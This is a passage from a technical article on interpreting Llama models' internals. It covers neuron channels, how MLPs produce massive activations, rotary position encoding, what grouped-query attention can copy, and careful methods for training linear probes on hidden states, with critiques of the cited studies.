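Avrahamy and colleagues combined gate and up channels to describe each neuron completely, with one text for positive activations and another for negative ones. In a trial on 20 Llama neurons, the positive description won 78% of its comparisons, while versions that ignored the sign of the up channels won 35% or less. This supports reporting the two signs separately, though the judge was again a language model. On 150 neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22, the final descriptions beat the best descriptions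 based on activating texts in 63 to 69% of comparisons for moderately strong activations. For the strongest activations, they nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combined activating texts with ordinary vocabulary projections.

#### Removing a channel

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels. After removing a channel v of length 1 from a gate vector w, the gate value becomes

w · x − (w · v)(v · x)

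The activation fell almost to zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and barely changed on other texts. Part of this contrast is expected, because each text was assigned to the channel with the largest v · x, whose removal the formula predicts will change the activation most. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the activation falls almost to zero, so the clean separation is still informative.

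For down vectors, they used Patchscopes to have the model express each vector in words, then counted the tokens it produced. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87 to 90% across the two models they tested. In Llama, removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that frequency by about 15% on average, with a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. The channels are therefore separate on average, but individual pairs can interact substantially.

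A neuron does not necessarily promote its channels' tokens directly. In a check on 20 gate vectors from Gemma-2-2B, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the ordinary projection, and their median rank was close to the middle of the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that channels reveal what the ordinary projection misses. But for a down vector, W̃ · down gives the exact direct effect on the logits. The neuron has little direct effect on a token in the middle of that list, whatever channel the token belongs to, because the channels' contributions to it cancel. The token can still matter through later layers.

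### How an MLP creates massive activations

The product in SwiGLU also explains how the second layer's MLP in Llama 2 7B can write massive activations. In their 2026 study of activation spikes and attention sinks, Sun and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights.

They found that for tokens with massive activations, SiLU leaves the vector of gate values nearly unchanged in this block. If we replace SiLU(z) with z, coordinate k of the MLP's output becomes

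y_k ≈ Σ_i down_i,k · (gate_i · x)(up_i · x) = xᵀ S_k x

The sum runs over all neurons i, and S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Such a matrix has perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The output is the sum of the eigenvalues, each multiplied by the squared component of x along its eigenvector. For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ_k is far larger than all the others, so only its direction s matters:

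y_k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)²

Sun and colleagues fold the norm's gain into the weights, which gives x a length of √d, where d is the width. If θ is the angle between x and s, then s · x = √d · cos θ, and

y_k ≈ λ_k · d · cos²θ

The last step printed in their paper has √d · cos θ, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The correct term is d · cos²θ. At perfect alignment, an output of 2,557 requires an eigenvalue of 0.62 with the correct formula and about 40 with the printed one. The square explains why the effect is so selective. An input at 60° to s gives an output about 91 times as large as an input at 87°, but without the square the ratio would be less than 10.

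The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together. Their ratio is the ratio of their eigenvalues, whatever the token. In Llama 2 7B, the two coordinates have values of 2,557 and −1,507 at a typical first token. Their ratio should stay at about −1.7 at other affected tokens, even if the values are smaller there.

The neurons responsible are unusual because their gate and up vectors point in almost the same direction. If a neuron's gate and up vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is φ, the two nonzero eigenvalues of the product are (cos φ + 1)/2 and (cos φ − 1)/2. When the vectors are perpendicular, as in most neurons, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, so neither dominates. When the vectors coincide, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, which leaves a single direction.

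#### One input coordinate in Llama 3.2 1B

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They checked six models and found that SiLU was close to the identity in only one. Their explanation starts with the MLP's input.

In one experiment, researchers fed random five-token sequences to Llama 3.2 1B and examined the normalized state entering the second layer's MLP. In the example shown, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. No other coordinate of the first token exceeded 2 in magnitude. They then gave the same MLP artificial random inputs and moved the largest value to a coordinate of their choice. The output had massive activations when the largest value was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742. Since these inputs did not come from text,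 the MLP's response to coordinate 894 must come from its weights.

The reason is again a square. Let z be the value of input coordinate i, and let z grow while the others stay fixed. A neuron whose gate vector has a positive entry there gets a large positive gate value, and SiLU leaves it almost unchanged. A negative entry closes the gate. The output then approaches

z² · Σ_j gate_j,i · up_j,i · down_j

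where the sum includes only neurons j with a positive gate entry. For coordinate 894, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the squared size of the terms. The predicted output points almost exactly along this neuron's down vector, at an angle of about 0.3°, and the vector has the same few extreme entries as the massive activations.

The two explanations conflict less than Mao and colleagues suggest. The output can grow with the square of the input as long as SiLU is close to the identity for the dominant neuron, even if it isn't for the rest of the MLP's 8,192 neurons. This only requires the dominant neuron's gate value to be large and positive, and SiLU keeps more than 95% of any value above about 3. A single coordinate is also a direction, so coordinate 894 could be the main part of what Sun and colleagues call s. If the residual stream were rotated, the same model would respond to a mixture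 of coordinates instead. However, Mao and colleagues' formula is a limit for very large z, so at z = 8.8 the other coordinates may still contribute.

#### The role of the norm

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the effect to the RMSNorm before the MLP. Its main case is Qwen3-4B, which, like Llama, uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU. In layer 7, where the model's massive activations appear, the first token's normalized state was much longer than those of other tokens. Only RMSNorm's gain can cause such a difference, and the first token's state was indeed concentrated in coordinates with a large gain. The MLP then amplified this state further, and Shi and colleagues consider the MLP the main cause.

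In the quadratic formula, an input twice as long produces an output four times as large, so even a moderate effect of the gain matters. Sun and colleagues' formula also includes this effect, but within λ and s, because they fold the gain into the weights. They describe something similar for full stops and line breaks in early attention blocks. The embeddings of these tokens align with the gain, which makes their normalized states longer, and several heads then attend mostly to the token itself. The token is then much like a first token, and its state moves towards s.

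Sun and colleagues list two MLPs that create the values in Qwen2.5 7B, and Cancedda found that the sink vector of Llama 2 70B forms in two steps, so the single layer in Shi and colleagues' title is not a general rule.

#### Whether SwiGLU is necessary

Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style 7B models with other blocks in place of the SwiGLU MLP.

| Block | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
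|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| GELU MLP | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69.3% |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 | 58.9% |
| Additional attention instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 637 | 73.9% |

All four models developed massive activations. These were almost as large with GELU as with SwiGLU, although a GELU neuron's output grows linearly rather than quadratically for large inputs. The quadratic formula therefore explains how the released Llama models produce these values, but not why training leads to them.

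Anyone who interprets Llama neurons from the texts that activate them most should treat the first position separately. Almost any token produces massive activations there, so the strongest examples for a neuron such as 1417 would be opening words with nothing else in common, and a description based on their meaning would be wrong.

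## Rotary positions and grouped-query attention

An MLP processes each token position separately, so a Llama model depends on attention for word order and for information from earlier tokens. Rotary encoding makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens without adding a position embedding to the residual stream. Some Llama models use grouped-query attention, which limits how much of a token's hidden state one layer can copy to other positions.

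### How rotary encoding works

In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each query and key has 128 numbers. Rotary encoding groups them into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates pair j by the angle m · g_j, where

g_j = base^(−j/64), for j = 0, 1, …, 63

Pair 0 turns by one radian (57°) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. The attention score is the dot product of the rotated query and the rotated key. Rotating both by the same angle would not change it, so only the difference between their angles matters. For a query at position m and a key at position n,

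score = Σ_j q_j · R((n − m) · g_j) k_j / √128

where R(a) rotates a pair by the angle a. The same query and key therefore get the same score at positions 15 and 10 as at positions 1,015 and 1,010. The model does not rotate the values, so distance affects how much weight a token gets but not what attention copies from it.

A pair's wavelength, the number of tokens over which it makes a full turn, is 2π/g_j. For the slowest pair, this is about 54,000 tokens at Llama 2's base of 10,000 and about 2.6 million at Llama 3's base of 500,000.

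| Pair | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 | about 12,000 |
| 48 | 6,283 | about 118,000 | about 945,000 |
| 63 | about 54,400 | about 2.56 million | about 20.5 million |

The last column differs because Llama 3.1 rescales some of the rotations to handle texts of up to 131,072 tokens. Machine Learning Mastery's *Rotary Position Embeddings for Long Context Length* explains that slow rotations help with context that spans many sentences and fast ones matter for nearby words, so Llama 3.1 slows the slow rotations further and leaves the fast ones unchanged. A configuration on Hugging Face with the 8B model's settings has a factor of 8, cutoffs of 1 and 4, and an original length of 8,192 tokens. Pairs with a wavelength below 8,192/4 = 2,048 tokens keep their speed, those above 8,192 turn eight times more slowly,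 and those in between get a blend of the two speeds. By this rule, 29 pairs stay the same, 29 slow down by the full factor, and six fall in between.

Code that recomputes attention scores from the weights has to include this step. Across a distance of 8,000 tokens, pair 40 turns by 16° with the scaling but would turn by 126° without it. If the query and key point the same way in this pair before rotation, leaving out the scaling changes its contribution from strongly positive to negative. Copies of the configuration are not always reliable for these settings. In *Update config.json*, for example, Inna432 proposed deleting both cutoffs and the original length from one copy for Llama 3.1 8B.

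### How position gets into a hidden state

In GPT-2, a researcher can subtract the learned position vector exactly from the first residual stream state. Llama adds no such vector, so its architecture defines no position subspace to remove.

Information about position can still enter the residual stream through attention, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head gives equal weight to all of them, the first token gets a weight of 0.1 at position 10 and 0.01 at position 100 (counting from one). If every text also starts with the same beginning-of-text token, the head's output contains a vector whose direction is fixed and whose length shrinks as the text goes on. A later layer or a probe could estimate the position from that length.

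Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, cite a proof that this restriction on attention is enough for a transformer to recover absolute positions. They doubt its practical relevance because it assumes that the network can approximate any function. Rotary encoding offers another route, since a token's distance from the first token is its absolute position. A head that compares each query with the first token's key can therefore produce a weight that depends on position.

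#### Measuring position in Llama 2

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much hidden states depend on position. They split each state into four parts:

h = overall mean + position average + text average + remainder

The position average is the mean state at one position over thousands of texts, minus the overall mean. The text average is the mean state over all positions in one text, minus the overall mean. The table gives the size of the position averages, measured as their largest singular value divided by that of all the states (after subtracting the overall mean), averaged over layers. The measurements used 512-token pieces of text with the first token removed, because it distorts such measurements.

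| Model | How position enters | OpenWebText | WikiText | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Vector added to the stream | 0.84 | 0.76 | not in this comparison |
| BLOOM (560 million weights) | Distance penalty on attention scores | 0.30 | 0.31 | not in this comparison |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary encoding | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

In GPT-2, the ratio is close to 1 at the input and drops to about 0.1 by the last layer. In Llama 2, it starts at 0.03 to 0.04. The input states contain no position information, so this small value must come from the limited sample and from some tokens being more common at certain positions. It is a useful baseline for the later layers. The ratio then jumps to between 0.06 and 0.22, depending on the texts, and stays almost constant until the last recorded layer. (Song and Zhong list 13 states for every model, so for Llama 2, with its 32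 layers, they probably list only a selection.)

Much of this plateau may come from massive activations. Removing the first token doesn't eliminate them, because Llama 2 7B also has them at the first full stop or line break. The average state at a position then depends on how often the first full stop falls there, and it falls more often at early positions. If each token had a 1 in 25 chance of being a full stop, and the massive activations outweighed everything else in the states, the ratio would be about 0.14, the value for OpenWebText, even if no state encoded its position.

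Other measurements by Song and Zhong fit this explanation. In most of the listed layers, the position averages vary almost entirely along a single direction, as they would if one fixed vector dominated them. A separate estimate of the number of directions that stand out from noise is about nine, so weaker position effects probably exist too. Repeating the measurement without coordinates 1415 and 2533 would show how strong these weaker effects are.

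The last listed state may already be a cleaner measurement. If it is the model's final state, the massive activations are gone by then, yet the ratio is still 0.15 to 0.19, well above the baseline. But this doesn't prove that the model stores a token's position as such. States near the start of a text also differ from later ones because the model has had little context.

Subtracting position averages is also riskier in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the position and text averages are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.05, so removing one barely affects the other. In Llama 2, the similarity is 0.19 to 0.32, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. The subtraction could remove information about the text, so balancing positions in a probe's training data is a better option.

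### Which rotations Llama uses

The fast pairs suit picking out a particular distance, because a shift of one token changes their contribution a lot, while the slow pairs suit matching content, because they give nearly the same score at any distance. Barbero and colleagues tested which pairs trained models rely on. A pair's contribution to the score can't exceed the length of its part of the query times the length of its part of the key, so they averaged these lengths for every layer.

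In Llama 3.1 8B, the query and key lengths are greatest among the slow pairs, from about pair 40 of 64 onwards. The values are not rotated and show no such pattern, which supports the view that the rotation causes it. Gemma 7B, the paper's main subject, also tends to have greater lengths in the slow pairs. A large length allows a large contribution but does not guarantee one, since the query and key may be perpendicular in that pair.

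Barbero and colleagues put the start of Llama's band at roughly 0.0001 radians per token, close to the 0.0006 they found for Gemma. But the formula they use gives 0.00027, and Llama 3.1's extra scaling lowers this to 0.000034, about 18 times slower than in Gemma. The two models are much more alike relative to the length of text they support. Where the band begins, a pair makes about 0.7 turns over Llama 3.1's 131,072 tokens and 0.8 turns over Gemma's 8,192. Perhaps models favour pairs that never complete a full turn, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models and a starting point read off a plot.

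Some heads do use the fast pairs. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the third head in the fourth group attends mainly to the current token. Such a head moves little information between positions, so its output is close to a fixed linear map of the normalized state at the same position.

A single head can't reliably attend to the current or previous token from content alone. If the same token occurs twice in a row and the two states are equal, their keys are also equal, so without rotation neither copy can get more than half of the attention. With rotation, a head can attend to the current token by using equal queries and keys, or to the previous token by setting them one token's rotation apart. Barbero and colleagues prove that a suitable key exists for any chosen distance, so rotary encoding doesn't necessarily make attention fade with distance, as is commonly believed.

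The argument also applies to the Llama 4 layers without rotary encoding. A head in these layers can't tell identical states apart by their distance, so it can find the previous token only if earlier layers have already made the states differ. In small Gemma-style models trained on Wikipedia, removing the rotation entirely raised perplexity from 4.46 to 4.86, while removing it from only the slowest quarter of the pairs gave 4.44. Llama 4 combines layers with and without rotation, so these results don't predict how well its design works.

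#### Massive values in queries and keys

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) looked at single coordinates instead of pairs. They called a coordinate massive if its length over all tokens of a text was more than five times the average for its head. In Llama 2 7B, the queries and keys have massive coordinates, at similar indices across heads, but the values do not. GPT-2 and OPT, which don't use rotary encoding, lack this pattern. Jin and colleagues conclude that rotary encoding causes it, but GPT-2 and OPT also differ from Llama in other ways.

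These massive values are different from the massive activations in the residual stream. They appear only after the model multiplies the normalized state by W_Q or W_K, the matrices that compute queries and keys, and their definition covers all tokens in a text, not just a few. Neither this pattern nor the preference for slow pairs singles out any coordinate of a hidden state, because the model rotates only queries and keys. However, someone who trains a probe on queries or keys can expect a few coordinates to have a much larger scale than the rest.

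To find out what the massive values do, the researchers replaced the largest entry of each query and key with an average while the model processed the prompt. As a control, they replaced the smallest entries instead. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Unchanged | Largest entries replaced | Smallest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
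| Finding a code in a long prompt | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
| Facts about cities, from memory | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |
| Facts about art, from memory | 93.5 | 64.0 | 93.0 |

Jin and colleagues interpret this as a difference between knowledge in the prompt, which needs the massive values, and knowledge in the weights, which mostly doesn't. The results on film reviews raise doubts about this interpretation. Guessing between positive and negative would give about 50%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its perplexity on the reviews also rose sharply, to around 80. The control is weak too, because the smallest entries add little to a dot product. A fairer comparison would replace medium-sized entries, or change the attention scores by an equal amount in some other way.

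### Reading query and key weights

Researchers can also project attention weights onto the vocabulary. For queries and keys, this means asking how strongly a token s would attend to a token t:

score(s, t, distance) = q(s) · R k(t) / √128

Here q(s) and k(t) are the query and key computed from the two tokens' normalized embeddings, and R rotates each pair of coordinates by its angle for the chosen distance. A simpler method leaves out R and multiplies W_Q and W_K together. In a Llama model, this gives the score at distance zero, where the query and key belong to the same position. Two different tokens can't occupy the same position, so the model never computes this score for them.

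How much this matters depends on the pairs the head uses. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0) in one pair and zero elsewhere. In pair 0, their dot product is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one, −0.99 at distance three and 0.96 at distance six. In pair 40 of Llama 3, the dot product is still 0.96 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. One list of tokens may therefore describe a head that relies on pairs that rotate slowly, but a head that uses pairs that rotate quickly needs a separate list for each distance. In the Llama 4 layers without rotary encoding, the lists don't need to specify a distance.

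Rotary positions don't complicate vocabulary readings of what a head copies, because the head's value and output matrices act the same way at every distance and can be combined into one fixed matrix.

### What grouped-query attention can copy

Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads. *LatentLLM* (2025) shows in its equations that the model repeats each key and value projection for neighbouring query heads. Query heads 0 to 3 use key-value head 0, heads 4 to 7 use key-value head 1, and so on. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one formula for ordinary and grouped attention, in which only the assignment of query heads to key-value heads differs. In both kinds of attention, the model concatenates the outputs of all query heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

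If x_n is the normalized state at position n, key-value head c computes the value v_c,n = W_V,c · x_n, which has 128 numbers. The attention output at position m is

output_m = Σ_h W_O,h · Σ_n α_h,mn · v_c(h),n

where α_h,mn is the attention weight that head h gives to position n, W_O,h is the head's part of the output matrix, and c(h) is its key-value head. Everything attention copies from position n has to pass through the eight vectors v_c,n, which together have 8 · 128 = 1,024 numbers.

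The eight value matrices stacked together form a matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, so its rank is at most 1,024. Whatever the weights, x_n can therefore change within a subspace of at least 3,072 dimensions without changing any of the values.

| Model | Numbers in all values of one token | Width | Largest share that attention can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 · 128 = 4,096 | 4,096 | all |
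| Llama 3 8B | 8 · 128 = 1,024 | 4,096 | 1/4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 · 64 = 512 | 2,048 | 1/4 |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 8 · 128 = 1,024 | 8,192 | 1/8 |
| Llama 3 405B | 8 · 128 = 1,024 | 16,384 | 1/16 |

A probe reads all 4,096 dimensions of a state in Llama 3 8B, so it may detect information that the next layer's attention block can't copy to any other position. For example, a probe might find a noun's grammatical number in the noun's hidden state. If the difference between singular and plural lies entirely in dimensions that the next layer's value projection doesn't read, the values of that layer can't carry it to a later verb.

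The bound applies only to copying within one layer. The same information can also influence other positions through the keys, which have another 1,024 numbers and help determine how much attention the token gets. It can change the length of the state vector, which changes the divisor in RMSNorm. A later layer may also copy what an earlier one could not, because each layer has its own value matrices and the MLP may move the information into directions that the next attention block reads.

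Most directions are also partly readable from the values, because a random direction has on average a quarter of its squared length in any fixed set of 1,024 dimensions. To test a particular property, one could train the same kind of probe on the 1,024 value numbers and on the hidden state. If only the hidden-state probe works, this layer's attention can't copy the property in a form that such a probe can detect.

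### Reading heads that share their values

In Llama 3 8B, the four query heads in a group share each token's value vector, but each head has its own attention weights and output matrix. A value vector v therefore has four direct vocabulary readings, W̃ · W_O,h · v, one for each head h in the group. For the same v, one head might raise the logit of "Paris" while another lowers it. A list of tokens for a key-value head is incomplete without the name of the query head whose output matrix produced it.

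*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) notes that sharing makes analysis easier because there are fewer keys and values to examine. Its model based on Llama 3 8B has eight values for each token and layer instead of 32. But there are still 32 head outputs, so tools such as *Attention Lens* (2023), which learned to translate the outputs of single heads in GPT-2 Small into tokens, would still need a separate translation for each query head.

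#### Relations encoded in the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, studied what heads copy in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Their method, MAPS, combines a head's value and output matrices with the embedding matrices. In the notation used here, it computes

M = W_U · W_O,h · W_V,c · W_Eᵀ

Each entry of M shows how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to the embedding of another. The test for the relation between countries and capitals measured how often the right capital was among the highest-scoring tokens for its country. For most relations in the Llama models, the cutoff was the top 25 tokens, which is about the same share of the vocabulary as the top 10 used for models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A head counted as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs passed.

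For untied models such as Llama 3.1 8B, the formula correctly uses W_E on the input side and W_U on the output side. As printed, it leaves out the gains of the norm before attention and the final norm. Software that folds these gains into the weights would include them, but anyone who applies the formula to Meta's original matrices has to add them.

One check compared the scores with each head's projected output at the last token of prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based scores and the outputs was 0.85 for countries and capitals, but only 0.36 for words and their last letters. The latter rose to 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself. A reading based on a token's embedding can thus miss what a head does once earlier layers have added context.

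In both Llama models, heads in the same group often implemented the same relation, or one promoted an answer that another suppressed. Elhelo and Geva call this a side effect of grouped attention. This is plausible because all heads in a group (four in the 8B model, eight in the 70B model) share a value matrix, so they start from the same 128 numbers for each token. Several such heads therefore don't count as independent discoveries of the same function.

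Elhelo and Geva also sorted the relations into four categories, including translation and factual knowledge. In both Llama models, 11% of the heads that implemented a relation covered more than one category, compared with 20% in Pythia 6.9B and 38% in GPT-2 XL. The share generally falls with model size, but Llama 3.1 8B's share is lower than its size would suggest, and they suspect grouped attention is the reason. The models also differ in training data and tokenizer, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

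Switching off the heads that MAPS selected tests their causal role. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while switching off random heads left it at 95%. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for nine of 11 relations they were still larger than both the drops from switching off random heads and the drops on unrelated tasks. MAPS found few relations in the early layers of any model, where heads may do work that can't be clearly expressed in tokens.

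#### Editing one head or four

Testing heads one at a time can also understate their effects when heads in the same group are similar. *A Implies B* (2024) studied how Mistral 7B, which has the same 32 query heads and eight key-value heads as Llama 3 8B, solves small logic problems. It replaced a head's activation with the one from a slightly different problem and measured how far the answer shifted. Replacing any one of heads 24 to 27 in layer 9, which form one group, had little effect, but replacing all four together shifted the answer clearly. Heads 25 and 26 attended to the rule needed for the answer, so the paper added them to its list of important heads. In Llama 3 too, a small effect from one head is therefore weak evidence that its group is unimportant.

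An edit to a key-value head changes the input to all four query heads, so it can't show which of them matters. To isolate one, a researcher can edit that query head's output before the output matrix mixes it with the others. Some implementations make four copies of each key and value before computing attention. An edit before the copying affects all four heads, while an edit to one copy affects only one, so researchers should report where they made the edit.

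## Probing hidden states in Llama models

A probe has access to the whole hidden state, including the dark directions that barely affect W̃'s output, whereas attention can copy only part of the state to other positions. A probe's results depend on how the researcher scales the states, which tokens are in the training set and how strongly the fit penalizes large weights. These choices matter in Llama models because the norms of hidden states grow with depth and the states of a few tokens have enormous entries.

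### Which vector to use

A researcher can train a linear probe on three versions of the same state.

| Input | Formula | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | h | Direction and length |
| Normalized state | h / r(h) | Direction |
| Input of the next block | γ ⊙ h / r(h) | Direction, with each coordinate rescaled by that block's gain |

A probe on raw states can succeed by using length. Suppose the state is (6, 8) after every true statement and (3, 4) after every false one. A probe that adds the two entries and subtracts 10.5 gives 3.5 and −3.5, so it separates them perfectly. But dividing by r(h) turns both states into (0.85, 1.13). The next block therefore receives the same vector either way and can't respond to the difference, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses it. (Length still affects how far the block's output turns the state.)

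Dividing by the root mean square can also make a feature easier to read. The states (6, 8) and (6, 0) have the same first entry, but after the division those entries are 0.85 and 1.41. A probe on normalized states may therefore do better than one on raw states, even though the normalized states contain less information.

Including the RMSNorm gain γ makes no difference to a linear probe trained without a penalty on large weights, provided no entry of γ is zero, because the probe can divide its weights by γ. With the penalty, the probe relies more on coordinates that the gain enlarges. The normalized state with the gain is therefore the best input for testing what the next block can easily use. The normalized state without the gain is better for comparing layers, since each norm has its own γ.

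Software can confuse normalized and unnormalized states, because the last entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states may already be normalized. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report that an earlier version of their study of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normalized this state twice. When they rebuilt the models' predictions from the doubly normalized state, the top token was right in 16 to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100% when they normalized once.

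### How scale changes the fit

Ridge regression, a common way to fit a probe, minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the solution separately for each principal component of the states. These components are perpendicular directions along which the states vary without correlation. With n examples, the weight on component i is

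w_i = cov_i / (σ_i² + λ/n)

where cov_i is the component's covariance with the label and σ_i² is its variance. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares.

Even a component unrelated to the label has some covariance with it by chance, typically σ_i · σ_f / √n, where σ_i and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the label, and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the component's weight is this covariance divided by the component's variance, or about σ_f / (σ_i · √n), which grows as the variance shrinks. The penalty prevents this growth by adding λ/n to the variance in the denominator.

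This limit is a fixed number, so its effect depends on the scale of the states. If the states at one layer are ten times as long as at another, their variances are 100 times as large, and the same λ is in effect 100 times weaker. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) measured a median length of about 2.5 after an early layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, while the average over the states of Llama 3 8B is about 12. When probes for different layers are trained on raw states with the same λ, their results therefore also reflect different amounts of regularization. Dividing each state by r(h) fixes this, as does dividing all states from a layer by a single number, which preserves their relative lengths.

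Massive activations cause a larger distortion. Suppose one in every 100 hidden states from Llama 2 7B belongs to a first token and has the values 2,557 in coordinate 1415 and −1,507 in coordinate 2533, while all other states have length 44. The first principal component then accounts for about 98% of the variance, and it shows only whether a token comes first. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia 12B (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated comparisons between layers. Once they removed these dimensions, the states changed smoothly with depth.

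Standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, doesn't solve the problem if the data still includes first tokens. In the example, coordinate 1415 has a standard deviation of about 254, so a difference of 1 between two ordinary tokens shrinks to 0.004. The probe can then barely use this coordinate at ordinary tokens.

Standardizing each coordinate also makes a ridge probe depend on the model's coordinate system, so rotating the residual stream can change the probe's predictions. Rotation has no effect on the predictions of a ridge probe trained on raw or normalized states. Whitening goes further and gives every principal component a variance of 1. All the denominators in the formula then become 1 + λ/n, so the penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor. The probe therefore has the same direction as one fitted by ordinary least squares, and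 the penalty no longer protects it against noisy, low-variance components.

### A procedure for training and checking a probe

1. Choose one kind of position, such as the last token of a name, and record the raw states there. Leave out the first token of the text or train a separate probe for it. In Llama 2 7B, treat the first full stop or line break the same way.
2. Split the data so that no word, person or passage appears in both the training and the test set.
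3. Normalize the states if length should not count. Compute any means and standard deviations from the training set only.
4. Choose the penalty for each layer on a validation set.
5. Train the same probe on the embedding layer, h_0, and predict the label from token identity alone and from position alone.
6. Repeat the training with random labels.

The state h_0 contains only the current token's embedding. If a probe predicts a place's continent from the last token of its name, endings such as "stan" or "burg" may be enough to predict the answer. A probe on layer 15 should therefore outperform one on h_0 before its accuracy is attributed to the layers in between. A linear probe on h_0 may miss some of what a token reveals, so a useful second baseline is to predict each token's most common training label. The position test is necessary because attention leaves traces of position in Llama's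 states.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* follows several of these steps. Its probes predicted one of nine possible answers, and all trials based on the same passage were in the same data split. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.1% in a 32B model and 11.6% in a 7B model, close to the 11.1% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that no information leaked from the training set to the test set.

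Hewitt and Liang's control task tests whether a probe has memorized individual words, which shuffled labels don't show. It gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If a probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used random labels and random embeddings as controls for probes on Llama 3 8B.

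Datta and colleagues omitted control tasks from their study of letter counting because no word appeared in more than one part of the data. Their probes predicted the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers of the Llama models. The split prevents probes from succeeding by memorizing words, but they could still use other clues. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, and different words can end in the same token. Baselines using word length and h_0 would show how much of the accuracy comes from such clues.

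Probing may not identify a single best layer for a model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B did best at block 14, 15 or 17 on three sets of natural-language questions, but at block 28 on a synthetic set. That last peak was arbitrary because several late blocks reached a perfect AUROC.

### Space, time and truth

Gurnee and Tegmark trained ridge probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 and found that these simple linear maps could recover the locations of places and the dates of people and events. In 2024, Heinzerling and Inui followed up by editing hidden states along directions linked to numerical properties such as birth years. Edits along the right direction altered the model's answers, so the model uses at least some of the information that these probes detect.

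Emneby and colleagues tested how far this depends on the way one fits the probe. They took 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and recorded the state of Llama 2 7B at the last token of each name, after layer 8. To test a direction v of length 1, they took a person's state and replaced its component along v with another person's:

h′ = h + (v · h_other − v · h) v

They then let the model complete "was born in 19" and compared the decade it predicted with the other person's birth decade. They tested an unregularized probe, a ridge probe, and a direction they had trained on the results of such swaps.

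| Direction | Squared error in predicting birth year | Squared error after the swap (decades) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The birth years have a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give a prediction error of 1. The unregularized probe predicted birth years best, but swapping along its direction did no better than leaving the state unchanged. The states had a variance of only 0.021 in this direction. The ridge probe used λ = 10,000, so λ/n was 1.25, which suppresses directions with this little variance.

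The unregularized probe's low prediction error is misleading because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the training data. With 8,000 examples and 4,096 weights, least squares would reduce the error to about 0.49 even if the states were pure noise. They also chose λ by its success in the swaps, which favours the ridge probe, so λ should be chosen on different people from those in the final test. Even the best direction left a typical error of about 2.5 decades. Still, the contrast between the first two rows is large and supports Gurnee and Tegmark's use of ridge regression. But they chose their penalty by prediction on new data, and the best penalty for prediction need not be the best for finding directions the model uses.

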